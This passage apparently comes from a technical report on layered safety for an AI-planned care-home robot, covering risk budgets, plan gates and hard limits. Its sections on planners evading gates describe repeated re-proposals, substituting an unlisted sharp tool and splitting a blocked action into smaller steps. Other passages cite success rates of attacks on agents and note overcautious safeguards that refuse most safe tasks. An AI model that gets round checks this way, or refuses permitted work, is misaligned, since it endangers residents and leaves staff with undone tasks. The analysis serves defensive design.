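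One experiment tested whether the policy needed the remaining budget, z, as an input by removing it while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy then left much of the budget unused and did the task considerably worse. It had to act cautiously all the time because its inputs no longer showed when it was close to the limit. Removing z made little difference on a simpler pendulum task, where every run started from nearly the same position and so the budget ran down in much the same way each time. A care-home shift is more like the double pendulum task, because two robots in identical positions at noon may have used very different amounts of their budgets.

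A policy trained with random starting budgets between 5 and 100 also worked with the specific budgets tested. A home could therefore lower the budget on a ward with frail residents without retraining the robot, as long as the new budget was within that range.

Sauté RL doesn't prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes adjusting the starting budget as training proceeds, and claims that this can reduce violations. After training, Sauté RL doesn't block actions that would exceed the budget, so the care-home robot would still need a separate gate, as it would with SafeVLA.

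### A tail-risk budget for software agents

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a shared budget to language-model agents. The tests used software workflows, in which an agent retrieves information and calls other programs, rather than robots.

Before each step, the system generates several possible outcomes and scores the safety cost of each. It then calculates the tail risk, a weighted average of the worst scores with the most weight on the very worst. Suppose it generates 20 outcomes, of which 18 score 0, one scores 4 and one scores 10. The ordinary average is 0.7. If the system considers only the worst 10% and weights them equally, the tail risk is 7. With a remaining budget of 5, it would reject the step, while a check based on the ordinary average would allow it.

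The decision depends on how the tail risk compares with the whole remaining budget:

- If the tail risk is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead.
- If the two are exactly equal, the step goes ahead and the workflow then stops.
- If the tail risk is higher, the system returns to the state before the step, rules out that action and tries another. After a set number of failed attempts, such as three, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the workflow.

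The check compares each action's risk with the whole remaining budget, so the first step of a workflow may use all of it. A robot with this rule would need a per-action cap even more than a robot with Tomashevskiy's rule.

In one group of tests on a benchmark of deliberate attacks, removing the budget constraint raised the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.2 from 48.4% to 81.25%. Without the constraint, the system did no better than an agent with no added defence. This shows that the check matters, but it does not show that a shared budget works better than a separate limit for each step.

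Two parts of the method would be hard to transfer to the care-home robot. One is the sampling of outcomes. If a hand-over has a 9 in 100,000 chance of harmful contact, 20 simulated attempts would show no harm 99.8% of the time, and the robot would then estimate the tail risk as zero. It would need a better way to estimate rare events, or a budget for near misses, which are more frequent.

Pan and colleagues' system checks an action's forecast harm against the remaining budget, but then subtracts the harm that actually occurs. If a dangerous step happens to end well, most of the budget remains for the next dangerous step. When a budget caps the chance of harm, this is equivalent to adding back risk the robot has already taken.

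### What renews the budget

A budget that renews too easily doesn't restrain a system. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example, although its limit applied to movement rather than risk and no AI planner was involved. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, a flight software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

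According to the FAA (2020), each MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds. The pilots could move it back with electric trim switches, but releasing the switch reset MCAS and renewed its allowance. If the sensor still indicated a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS could move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees from its current position, however far it had already moved.

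The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, describes the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. One sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart on the other side of the aircraft. In the last phase of the flight, the stabilizer automatically moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. Each activation could command at most 2.5 degrees of movement, but 20 full activations would have added up to 50 degrees.

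About half a minute before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, two momentary trim inputs renewed the allowance. Five seconds later, the stabilizer moved nose-down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

The resets were only one of several faults. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and on the Lion Air aircraft an earlier repair had left that sensor miscalibrated. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted movement. According to the NTSB, the simulator tests behind that assessment reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure or the alarms it would set off. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same problem, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

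The FAA required changes before the aircraft could fly again. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep. The pilots can still interrupt it, but when it resumes it can use only what is left of its total allowance of 2.5 degrees. It resets only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. A separate limit stops it from moving the stabilizer to a position that would leave the pilots too little control, and MCAS doesn't activate if the two sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.

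The care-home robot's budget could have the same weakness. Suppose the robot stops when its budget runs out, and pressing "resume" sets the counter back to zero. A nurse who presses it four times in a shift allows a total risk of about 5 in 1,000, probably without realising it. The button should let the robot continue only with whatever budget is left. If a manager grants more, the software should record an increase in the shift's budget and keep the old total.

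The risk budget should carry over across restarts and tasks. If the counter that tracks it exists only in the planner's working memory, a software crash erases it, so the safety controller should store the counter where it survives a loss of power. If each task received a fresh budget, the risk over a shift of 100 tasks could reach almost 100 times the intended limit.

If the budget resets at each shift change, a robot could use one full budget in the last ten minutes of a shift and another in the first ten minutes of the next, for a total risk of 2 in 1,000 within 20 minutes. A rolling total prevents this by adding up the charges from the past eight hours. Each charge expires eight hours after the robot incurs it, regardless of when the shift changes.

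### Unknown length, and a budget of zero

Tomashevskiy's formula requires the number of remaining steps, which a care home can't know in advance. If the software expects 1,000 movements and the robot always uses its full limit, then on a day with 1,400 movements there is no budget left for the last 400. If the software expects 2,000 and the robot makes only 1,000, half the budget is left over and the robot has been more cautious than it needed to be.

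The software could instead allow each movement a fixed fraction of what is left. With a fraction of one thousandth, the first movement may again use 1 in a million. After 1,000 movements at the limit, 37% of the budget remains, and the next movement may use about 3.7 in 10 million. The budget never runs out, and nobody has to predict the length of the shift. But the allowance keeps shrinking, so a resident who needs help in the evening may find the robot slower or more likely to refuse a task than in the morning.

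Under the other rules, the robot can use up its risk budget in the middle of a task. Tomashevskiy's limit on the next action is then zero, so it would allow only an action with no risk. Pan and colleagues' agents can give a safe response and stop, but a robot that is pouring tea can't safely hold still.

The robot therefore needs a reserve for ending its work safely. If putting down whatever it is holding and driving back to its charging station carries a risk of up to 2 in 100,000, the gate should treat the budget as used up when only that much is left. From then on, it should allow only movements that help to finish the retreat. The size of the reserve depends on the situation, since a robot with an empty gripper next to its charging station needs much less than one halfway through a hand-over. The gate should therefore check before each movement that the budget left afterwards would still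 be enough for a retreat.

Stopping also has consequences that the budget doesn't count. If the robot stops at 2 p.m., Mrs Lee goes without water unless a nurse brings it. The home should have somebody ready to take over before the robot reaches the reserve, so that staff aren't tempted to reset the counter.

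## How a planner behaves under the constraints

When a gate refuses an action, the planner still has a task to complete. Suppose Mrs Lee asks for water and the gate refuses the hand-over because too little of the risk budget is left. The planner might set the cup on her table, as the designers hoped. It might also propose the same hand-over again, propose it under a different description, or do nothing until somebody notices.

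A planner's behavior depends partly on how much information it has about the constraints. An uninformed planner receives only the task, while an informed planner also receives the rules, usually as text in its prompt. A trained planner has learned from examples or penalties that reflect the rules. Designers can put a gate behind any of these planners.

### Uninformed and informed planners

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) compared the first two on 20 simulated household tasks, such as putting salmon in the fridge. Each run had one to five rules, for example that the robot must close the fridge after opening it. As the planner, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose one action at a time. The researchers made sure every task could be done within the rules and gave the planner a worked example of the task itself, so most of the difficulty was in following the rules.

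A further version added the Safety Chip, a plan gate that checks every action before the robot carries it out. Like RoboGuard, it uses a language model to write the rules as formulas and a state machine to check actions against them. If the next action would break a rule, the chip blocks it, a language model explains the violation, and the planner tries again. The planner starts without the rules and gets information about one only after proposing an action that would break it.

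The researchers also ran simpler tasks with rules such as "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom", which covered only the order of room visits.

| Arrangement | Household tasks completed | Household runs with no rule broken | Room-order tasks completed | Room-order runs with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed planner | 94% | 30% | 90% | 38% |
| Informed planner, rules worded by experts | 96% | 62% | 100% | 54% |
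| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 88% | 94% | 76% | 84% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Putting the rules in the prompt roughly doubled the share of household runs that complied, but the informed planner still broke a rule in 38% of runs. With the chip and correct formulas, it broke no rules and completed slightly more tasks. The perfect score partly reflects the design, because the same state machine blocked the actions and scored the runs, and the simulator supplied the exact position and state of every object. A robot relying on a camera would do worse. The third row shows the effect of a mistranslated rule, which can allow a forbidden action and also block a permitted one that the task needs.

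Yang and colleagues don't report how often the chip blocked an action, but we can estimate it from their figures. Without the chip, the planner that hadn't been told the rules broke at least one in 70% of household runs, so the chip must have blocked at least one action in about the same share of runs. For a planner that had been told the rules, the share would probably have been only about 38%. Telling the planner the rules is therefore worthwhile even with a reliable gate, because fewer actions need to be blocked, though the researchers did not test the two together.

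The informed planner did worse with long lists of rules. On a physical four-legged robot with an arm, it kept every rule in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in none with more than five. The version with the chip kept every rule and completed 98% of its tasks. This test covered only two tasks, and current models would probably handle ten rules better than a GPT-4 from 2023. In three more tests, a rule contradicted the task. The informed planner tried to finish the task anyway and broke the rule, while the chip stopped the run before any violation.

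*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) separates the effects of information and enforcement more cleanly. It describes a language model that directs a team of robots, and two of the versions it compares received the same prompt and differed only in whether software could stop a flawed step. Giving the model a list of the robots' real skills raised the share of its actions that matched a listed skill from 51% to 96%. The rate at which faulty steps reached the robots was still 23% without enforcement, but fell to zero when enforcement was added. The enforcing version also blocked all eight faults that the researchers introduced, with no false alarms, though with so few cases the true blocking rate could be as low as 68%.

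### What a refusal costs

Rules in a prompt can also make a planner refuse harmless work. *RoboSafe* (2025) compares several safeguards on simulated household robots with GPT-4o as the planner. The figures below are averages over three planner designs.

| Safeguard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Poex: safety rules in the prompt | 75% | 39% |
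| AgentSpec: fixed rules written by people | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe: a model judges each action | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

With rules in the prompt, the planners carried out nearly as many hazardous tasks as they did without them, but fewer than half as many safe ones. The fixed rules seldom interfered with safe tasks but missed most of the hazards. ThinkSafe blocked nearly all tasks, both safe and hazardous.

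RoboSafe did better because it considers the context of an action. Turning on a microwave, for instance, is harmless unless there is a fork inside. Before such an action, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and their condition, retrieves the three most similar earlier cases, and writes a short logical test that ordinary software can run. If the test detects a hazard, RoboSafe blocks the action. A second check reviews recent steps for anything the planner has left undone. For example, if the planner has turned on the stove and not turned it off within two steps, the software inserts "turn off the stove" into the plan and then lets the planner continue.

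Without a safeguard, the planners correctly refused only 2.3% of the hazardous instructions, compared with 90% for RoboSafe. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks.

RoboSafe lowered the success rate on safe tasks by about 7 percentage points. If the care-home robot had 100 tasks a shift, the same loss would leave about seven for a nurse to finish, which seems acceptable. Results were much worse on long tasks with hazards that develop over several steps. RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10% to only 37%, and ThinkSafe lowered it to 6%, apparently by blocking steps that the task needed.

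### Planners trained with the constraints

Training can reduce unsafe proposals without a long list of rules in the prompt. Tayal and Nambi achieved a lower safety cost and a higher success rate with ShieldVLA than with SafeVLA, but training may not improve both. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), which presents a dataset for training robot models to reject malicious instructions, cites trade-offs between taking safe paths and finishing tasks that were found with LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark with 19,664 collision-free demonstrations.

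A planner can learn to refuse tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains software agents to choose at each step between calling another program, answering, and refusing with a reason. The agent also learns when a safety check is worth the time, so it can skip the check on routine steps. A care-home planner trained this way would decline some tasks that the gate would otherwise have refused. The gate would then refuse fewer tasks, but the number left undone might stay the same.

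Designers can also leave the safety filter on during training. The main advantage is that the robot then practises in the positions the filter pushes it into, which might prevent the erratic behaviour that Hu and colleagues saw when their filter lifted the arm to unfamiliar heights. In theory, though, the network may not learn to keep its own commands within the limit. If the filter clamps the base at 1 m/s, commands for 1.4 m/s and 1 m/s produce the same movement and the same reward, so training doesn't favour the lower one. If the clamp later fails, a command for 1.4 m/s will drive the base at that speed.

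A small penalty for each correction by the filter would train the network to keep its commands within the filter's limits. If the penalty is too large, the network learns to stay so far from those limits that it never reaches for a cup near anyone. To test whether the network relies on the filter to correct its commands, the designer can switch the filter off in simulation and count how many commands exceed the limits.

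### Working at the edge of a limit

A planner that searches for the fastest permitted plan will usually end up right at a limit, because the limit is what stops the plan from being faster. Small errors in the limit therefore matter a great deal.

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a humanoid in a kindergarten that has to put objects down at least 10 cm from the edge of a table, in case a child bumps into it. Suppose the care-home robot follows the same rule. Reaching further over the table takes longer, so the quickest permitted spot for Mrs Lee's cup is exactly 10 cm from the edge. If the robot aims there and its placements are normally distributed around that spot with a standard deviation of 1 cm, half of the cups end up too close to the edge.

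With the same arm and the same errors, a planner that was not optimized for speed and chose a spot at random between 10 and 50 cm from the edge would break the rule only about 1% of the time. If the camera also locates the edge 2 cm too far out, the rate rises to 98% for the fast planner and 5% for the random one.

The remedy is to give the planner a stricter limit than the real one. With a target of 13 cm, random errors would bring the cup too close about once in 700 placements. Allowing for the camera fault as well would require a target of 15 cm. Odinokov and Yavorskiy instead propose training a model on simulated tables to recognise edges reliably and override the planner, but they report no measurements.

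This behaviour follows from the mathematics of optimisation, and Iterative Risk Allocation relies on it to identify movements at the edge of their margin. Tomashevskiy found smaller gaps between shielded cars and other traffic, which is consistent with this behaviour but doesn't prove it. The argument applies most strongly to numerical route planners and to VLAs trained to be fast. A language model that writes a plan in words doesn't calculate an optimum, so it will approach its limits less consistently.

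### Proposing again after a refusal

Suppose the plan gate misses 5% of bad plans, and the planner responds to each refusal with another bad plan. If the gate's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten plans gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

So a gate that stops 19 bad plans out of 20 may fail two times in five against a planner that keeps trying.

Attempts are rarely independent, and correlation between them can raise or lower the chance that a bad plan gets through. If the planner keeps submitting the same plan and the gate always gives the same answer, ten attempts have the same 5% chance of success as one. If instead the gate misses 10% of bad plans in cluttered rooms and none in tidy ones, and half the rooms are cluttered, the average miss rate is still 5%. But at least one of ten attempts succeeds in 65% of cluttered rooms and no tidy ones, or about 33% overall.

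Correlation is harmful if the planner uses each refusal to find a plan that the gate accepts. Suppose, with invented rates, that the gate misses 5% of bad plans on the first attempt, 10% on the second and 20% on the third. The chance that a bad plan gets through in three attempts is then 32%, compared with 14% if the misses were independent and the rate stayed at 5%. The Safety Chip tests don't provide real rates, because the chip missed nothing once its formulas were right.

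Yang and colleagues argue against withholding the reason for a refusal. If the gate only blocks the action, the planner has no new information and is likely to propose the same action or a similar one. In their example, a planner asked to reach the toilet proposes walking to the bathroom. The chip rejects this, with the explanation that the robot has to enter the living room first. The planner then proposes the living room, and the chip rejects that because the bedroom has to come before it. The third proposal, the bedroom, is allowed, and the rest of the plan follows. Without the explanations, the planner would have had to guess the order.

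Evidence from software agents also favours feedback. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that ToolSafe, a system that intervenes at each step, cut harmful calls to other programs by 65% on average. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work, even under attack. Explanations can help a planner find loopholes as well as safe plans, but in these results the benefit outweighed that risk.

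The 40% figure assumes that every proposal is bad. In practice, a planner will sometimes propose a safe plan, and the attempts end once the robot carries it out. If half of all proposals are safe and the gate never refuses a safe one, a bad plan gets through in under 5% of tasks, however many attempts the planner has. If a weaker planner makes only one safe proposal in ten, a cap on attempts has the following effect.

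| Attempts allowed | Bad plan carried out | Safe plan carried out | Task passed to a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 10.0% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 25.9% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 54.6% | 20.9% |

Lowering the cap from ten attempts to three prevents about half of the bad plans but also about half of the safe ones, and it triples the nurse's share of the tasks. The ratio of bad plans to safe ones is the same in every row because the cap doesn't change the quality of the planner or the gate. With the better planner, a cap of three would send only 11% of tasks to a nurse.

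Attempts also take time. The general-purpose model that Zhu and colleagues tried as a reviewer took about 20 seconds per check. At that speed, ten attempts would keep Mrs Lee waiting for more than three minutes.

A system could pass the task to a better planner before involving a nurse. KAIKAKU's *AEGIS*, unrelated to the safety filter of the same name, tests a similar approach on robot arms. It hands control to a stronger policy when it predicts a failure. Its developers criticise methods that ask the same failing policy to try again. In simulation, *AEGIS* recovered 10.1% of episodes that the robot would otherwise have lost, about twice as many as a control method that used the stronger policy equally often. The gain is modest and the failures were clumsy movements, not refused plans, so the result gives only weak support for escalating after a refusal.

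### Finding a way around a rule

When the gate refuses an action, the planner still pursues the same goal. For example, a nurse asks the care-home robot to open a parcel, and the denylist names knives and scissors. The planner proposes scissors, and the gate refuses. The planner then proposes the letter opener on Mrs Lee's desk, which is just as sharp but isn't on the list. It selects the letter opener because that is the next-best tool for the job, which requires no malice or cunning.

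*Physical Agentic AI* observed a milder form of this substitution. When the model couldn't link part of its plan to anything real, it filled in a plausible value that did exist, which passed a check that covered only names. In the care home, a planner that couldn't find Mrs Lee's cup might name the nearest glass instead, which could be the one containing denture cleaner. Such results suggest that a planner would choose an equally harmful target after a refusal, but this is an inference. A rule that states the reason, such as "nothing sharp", covers the letter opener if the vision system can recognise sharpness. The gate could also apply a short allowlist to every attempt after the first refusal.

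A planner can get around a limit on single actions by splitting one action into several. Suppose no single movement may carry a risk of more than 9 in 100,000, and handing Mrs Lee a full mug of hot tea carries 20 in 100,000. The gate blocks the hand-over, so the planner divides it into three movements: bring the mug close, bring it to her hand, and let go. If each carries about 7 in 100,000, the gate allows all three, although the total risk hasn't changed. The shift's budget still records the full 20 in 100,000, but the cap on single actions has failed to block the hand-over. Applying the cap to the whole hand-over, however many movements it takes, would close this gap.

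Some hard limits have the same weakness. If the robot may push an object no more than 10 cm in one movement, ten pushes can move Mrs Lee's oxygen concentrator a metre. The limit should apply to the object's distance from its starting position.

Experiments show that sequences of permitted steps can be dangerous. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a deliberate attack on software agents that combines individually harmless calls into a dangerous sequence. In the long tasks in *RoboSafe*, planners produced such sequences without anyone trying to hide them, for instance by turning on a stove and then doing something else. A planner might also split an action on its own because a gate refused the whole action. This concern is so far theoretical but plausible, since planners are designed to break tasks into smaller steps.

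Saving up the budget for one risky step is also mostly theoretical. A planner could make a refused hand-over permissible by delaying it until evening if the rule loosens the limit as unused budget accumulates. Sootla and colleagues' trained policy used information about its remaining budget, but that falls short of saving the budget for a single dangerous act. The cap on each action would also remove most of the incentive to do so.

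### Freezing and going back and forth

Constraints can also keep a robot from doing useful work. ThinkSafe's planners finished only 24% of safe tasks, and staff would soon want to switch off a robot that performed like that.

A stop can also leave a hazard in place. In one test on a small physical arm, RoboSafe prevented the arm from swinging a knife, but only after the arm had picked it up. A care home robot stopped at that point would still be holding the knife, and it would need another plan for putting it down safely.

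Sometimes the planner responds only to the latest refusal and cycles endlessly between plans the gate has already refused. Suppose the robot can reach Mrs Lee through the lounge or along the corridor. The gate refuses the lounge because it is crowded, so the planner proposes the corridor. The gate refuses the corridor because a nurse has closed it, and the planner proposes the lounge again. Yang and colleagues' system keeps every explanation for a refusal in the planner's prompt, which should make such loops less likely. The gate could also keep its own list of refused plans and end the task if the planner proposes one again unchanged.

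If a robot arm must stop when a person is within 50 cm and may resume as soon as the distance is greater, someone standing still at 50 cm can make it stop and start repeatedly, because the measured distance varies by a few centimetres. Engineers avoid this by using two thresholds, so that the arm stops at 50 cm and resumes only at, say, 70 cm.

If no permitted plan exists, the planner should recognise this early. The Safety Chip can, because its state machine shows whether any path still leads to an acceptable end. In the three tests where a rule contradicted the task, it stopped without entering an unsafe state. A care-home robot should then tell the nurse which rule blocks the task, so she can bring the water herself or ask a manager to change the rule.

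In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found that input that merely sounds like a safety warning can halt a robot controlled by an LLM. The prompt instructions they tried as a defense also weakened responses to real hazards.

### A test of refusing and asking for help

In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that direct a VLA. The planner calls the VLA as a tool for each movement, for example with the instruction "pick up the cup". According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human intervention when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it tests whether the planner monitors its surroundings and enforces safety constraints.

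Testing a planner's calls makes more sense than testing what it writes. *Beyond Task Success* cites research on software agents whose refusals in text did not reliably carry over to their calls. A care-home planner could tell the nurse it won't touch the pill box and still call the VLA to clear the whole table.

The three abilities also help with different problems. Suppose the nurse says, "Bring Mrs Lee the bottle from the fridge." If the only bottle contains liquid medicine, the planner should refuse the call. If the fridge has a child lock that the gripper can't open, it should predict failure instead of pulling at the door. If there are two unlabelled bottles, it should ask the nurse which one she means. A planner that did well only at refusing might refuse in all three cases, and the nurse wouldn't learn that the fridge was locked or that there were two bottles.

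Neither announcement gives a score for ASIMOV-Agentic, and the model card from Google DeepMind (2026) refers to a separate technical report for the results. The safety gains Google reports for Gemini Robotics ER 2 come from other benchmarks. Hansen and Xu add that the model halted a humanoid because a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. They don't say how many times they tried this or how often it failed.

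Scores would be most useful if reported with the rate of needless refusals and questions. A planner can ask for help too rarely, as SafeGate did on ambiguous commands, or so often that it saves the nurse little work. The developer also wrote the benchmark, so an independent test would carry more weight. Even a high score would measure only the planner's judgement, and a gate that doesn't depend on the planner would still have to stop the calls the planner should have refused.

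## What the layers achieve together

When a nurse asks a care-home robot to give Mrs Lee her tea, the robot's planner proposes handing her the cup. That action must pass the denylist, the risk budget and the hard limits before the tea reaches her.

### One command through three checks

The plan gate first checks the plan's targets against the denylist. It finds no match, because the robot may hold out a cup for somebody to take even though it may not grasp people.

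The gate then checks the budget. It estimates the risk of the hand-over at 9 in 100,000. The shift's remaining budget is 40 in 100,000, which is enough for the hand-over and a safe retreat afterwards, so the gate deducts the hand-over's risk and approves the plan.

The hard limits apply once the arm moves. Suppose the VLA commands the arm to move at 0.8 m/s towards Mrs Lee, who is sitting against the back of her chair. The safety filter lowers this to 0.23 m/s, the permitted speed for a chest that can't recoil. If the filter fails, the safety controller stops the arm when it reaches the controller's own limit.

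This order saves computing time, because comparing a target with a list is quick, while estimating the risk of a hand-over may take a simulation. *CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse robot that runs its fastest check first. That check takes 12 milliseconds and catches about 15% of the problems before a 380-millisecond check begins. On routine tasks, the robot skips the slower check.

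The order of the checks also affects whether approvals remain valid, because a later check can change what an earlier one approved. If the filter slows the arm from 0.54 to 0.13 m/s, each metre of movement takes 7.7 seconds instead of 1.9. If the gate used the original speed, a budget that counts seconds spent close to a person would record only a quarter of the actual time. If the filter steers the arm around a vase, the elbow may come close to the oxygen dial, which was not part of the original plan. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that safety properties that hold at one level can be silently violated at another. The software should therefore count the robot's actual movement against the budget, and the filter should handle forbidden zones and speed limits in the same calculation.

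The check closest to the motors is final because nothing after it can alter the command. But it can only add restrictions, so a movement towards the medicine drawer is still forbidden even if its force is far below the limit.

Zhu and colleagues apply the same principle to permissions. Their planner can control the robot only under a "lease" from each gate, limited to the current task, action or irreversible operation, such as opening the gripper. Only the gate that reviews the instruction can end a task. The later gates can block a step, but they leave the planner to decide what to do instead because the small models that act as reviewers have limited reasoning ability.

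### When the checks disagree

Letting any layer veto an action works only if doing nothing is safe. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. If the plan gate has a fixed rule against hot objects near children, it withdraws its approval and the robot freezes, still holding the pan, while the child keeps approaching.

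In this proposal, the two gates work together. The software represents the danger as a moving zone around the child, which the motor gate can stop the robot from entering. The zone's radius is 1 m because the pan is hot; it would be 0.3 m if a collision were the only danger. The plan gate lets the robot continue as long as the motor gate can keep that distance. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down farther away. The plan gate rejects the plan or refers it to a person only if the motor gate signals that it can't keep the distance. The example is hypothetical, so it shows how the gates could work together but not how reliably they would.

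Designers have to decide in advance which rules take priority when they conflict. In the care home, preventing injury could come first, then protecting objects and places, then staying within the risk budget and completing the task. If the budget runs out while the robot is holding hot tea over Mrs Lee's lap, it should still move the cup to the nearest safe surface and record the overrun. If a resident stumbles towards the robot in a narrow corridor and the only free space is the medicine room, the robot should back through the forbidden doorway. The limits on force and speed still apply in both cases, because the robot could also hit someone while retreating. A legged robot that falls when it loses power needs an exception even to the emergency stop.

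*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a fixed sequence for exceptions. The robot secures whatever it is holding, announces what is happening, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. Securing the held object first deals with both the hot pan and a tilted teapot. The gate must still allow the movements needed for the retreat, as it must when the risk budget is used up.

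Eide and Holt would require a score of at least 98% for handling exceptions this way before a robot could work with less supervision in an institution. They describe their thresholds as proposals, not as values tested to be optimal. If the score is the share of exceptions handled correctly, a robot that scores 98% and has ten exceptions a day would mishandle one every five days on average.

### Multiplying the layers

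Chemical plants also rely on several safeguards, and their engineers estimate the combined effect with layer of protection analysis. They start with the number of demands, meaning the occasions each year when something dangerous happens that the safeguards have to stop. They then multiply by each safeguard's chance of failing on demand:

accidents per year = demands per year × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose the care-home robot's planner proposes something dangerous ten times a year, and each of three layers fails one time in ten. The result is

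10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one accident in a hundred years.

Each layer's failure rate depends partly on how often staff test it. If a safeguard breaks down unnoticed about once every five years and staff test it once a year, a breakdown lasts six months on average before they find it, so the safeguard is out of action about 10% of the time. With monthly tests, this falls to under 1%.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of whatever created the need for them. The planner's own caution therefore shouldn't count as a layer, because a planner that has misunderstood an instruction is likely to misjudge the danger too.

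Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a dirty camera. That cause disables all three layers in 1 demand out of 100. The other failures coincide in only about 7 demands out of 10,000, so the total is

10 × (0.01 + 0.0007) ≈ 0.11

accidents a year. The shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of them. The same calculation shows what a designer could gain by adding or changing a layer.

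| Arrangement | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully independent layers | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Three layers that share a tenth of their failures | 0.11 | 9 years |
| Four layers that share a tenth of their failures | 0.10 | 10 years |
| Three layers, one of them free of the shared cause | 0.018 | 55 years |

Adding a fourth layer that uses the same camera as the existing three prevents almost no further accidents, whereas making one of those three independent of the camera prevents more than four fifths of the accidents.

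Even 0.11 may be optimistic for this robot, because its safeguards catch different dangers and so often can't back each other up. Of the ten demands, suppose that all three layers could stop four, two layers could stop another three, and only one layer could stop the rest. Even with fully independent layers, the expected number of accidents is

4 × 0.001 + 3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33

per year, or one every three years. About 90% of them come from the three demands that only one layer can stop. The designer should therefore look first for dangers with a single safeguard. Pushing the oxygen dial is one, because only the denylist protects it. A simple cover over the dial would add an independent layer.

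### What the safeguards share

The survey *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's technology into four levels, from sensors and motors up to cloud services, and observes that failures rarely stay at the level where they begin. The three safeguards draw on several of these levels, so one fault can weaken more than one safeguard.

| Shared part | Example of a fault | Effect on the safeguards |
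|---|---|---|
| Camera | Soup splashes onto the lens | The robot misjudges its distance from people, misses the pill box and underestimates risk |
| Map | Mrs Lee has changed rooms | Forbidden zones and personal risk caps apply in the wrong room |
| Computer | The main processor freezes | The denylist and budget checks stop together |
| Power | The battery voltage drops | Sensors restart during a movement, and the budget counter loses its latest entries |
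| Author of the rules | The author forgets that old skin tears easily | The speed limit is too high, the denylist permits the contact and the budget charges too little for it |

Fixed caps on joint speed are the most reliable safeguard, because a separate safety controller with its own joint sensors can enforce them even if the camera is dirty, the map is outdated or the main processor has frozen. But the controller doesn't help if the person who set the limit chose the wrong one. The best defence against that error is for someone else, preferably a person who knows the residents, to work through the hazards independently.

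In Zhu and colleagues' system, all three gates normally share the same cameras, written safety policy and decision model, which returns a score instead of writing text. The planner also reads the policy, so if the policy doesn't mention a hazard, the planner and all three gates may miss it.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, measured this kind of gap with software that turns written laboratory safety rules into automatic checks. They tested it on 70 unsafe scenarios. Even with correct translations of the rules, the software missed 16 scenarios because it lacked the necessary types of check, such as one that tracks chemical reactions that release heat. Neither better translation nor running the same checks twice could have caught these 16 cases.

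Separate AI models may also share weaknesses. Kim and colleagues want safeguards to share as little as possible with the model they monitor, including training data. They concede this is hard to ensure, because models from different companies may have been trained on overlapping data. Robots in a fleet can also depend on the same remote software updates, so one faulty update could change the checks on all of them.

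Gao and colleagues recommend that each safety requirement specify which observations and resources it depends on and how the robot can respond if they fail. For the care-home robot, the denylist entry might read "needs the camera; if the camera fails, touch nothing new". *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports a single trial of this kind of response on a humanoid. Researchers disconnected its camera in the middle of an interaction, and the robot withheld movement instead of acting on old images.

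### A rocket launch as a layered system

US rules for commercial rocket launches combine a risk budget, protected areas and limits on flight. The main rule, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the government's online eCFR, allows an operator to start a flight only if all the risks to the public are within set limits. For an orbital launch, the criteria apply from liftoff until the rocket enters orbit.

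The budget caps the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public. When the rule was adopted in 2020, the cap was 0.0001 casualties per launch, or one expected casualty per 10,000 launches. According to the FAA guidance document *AC 450.101 1*, the total must include harm from falling debris, explosions, toxic releases and distant blast waves.

A separate cap protects each individual. Under the US regulations in force in May 2025, as republished by the website CustomsMobile, the chance of becoming a casualty may not exceed 1 in a million per launch for a member of the public, or 1 in 100,000 for someone who works at a neighbouring launch operation. The care home could also set different caps for different groups, with the strictest for residents, who are the most easily hurt.

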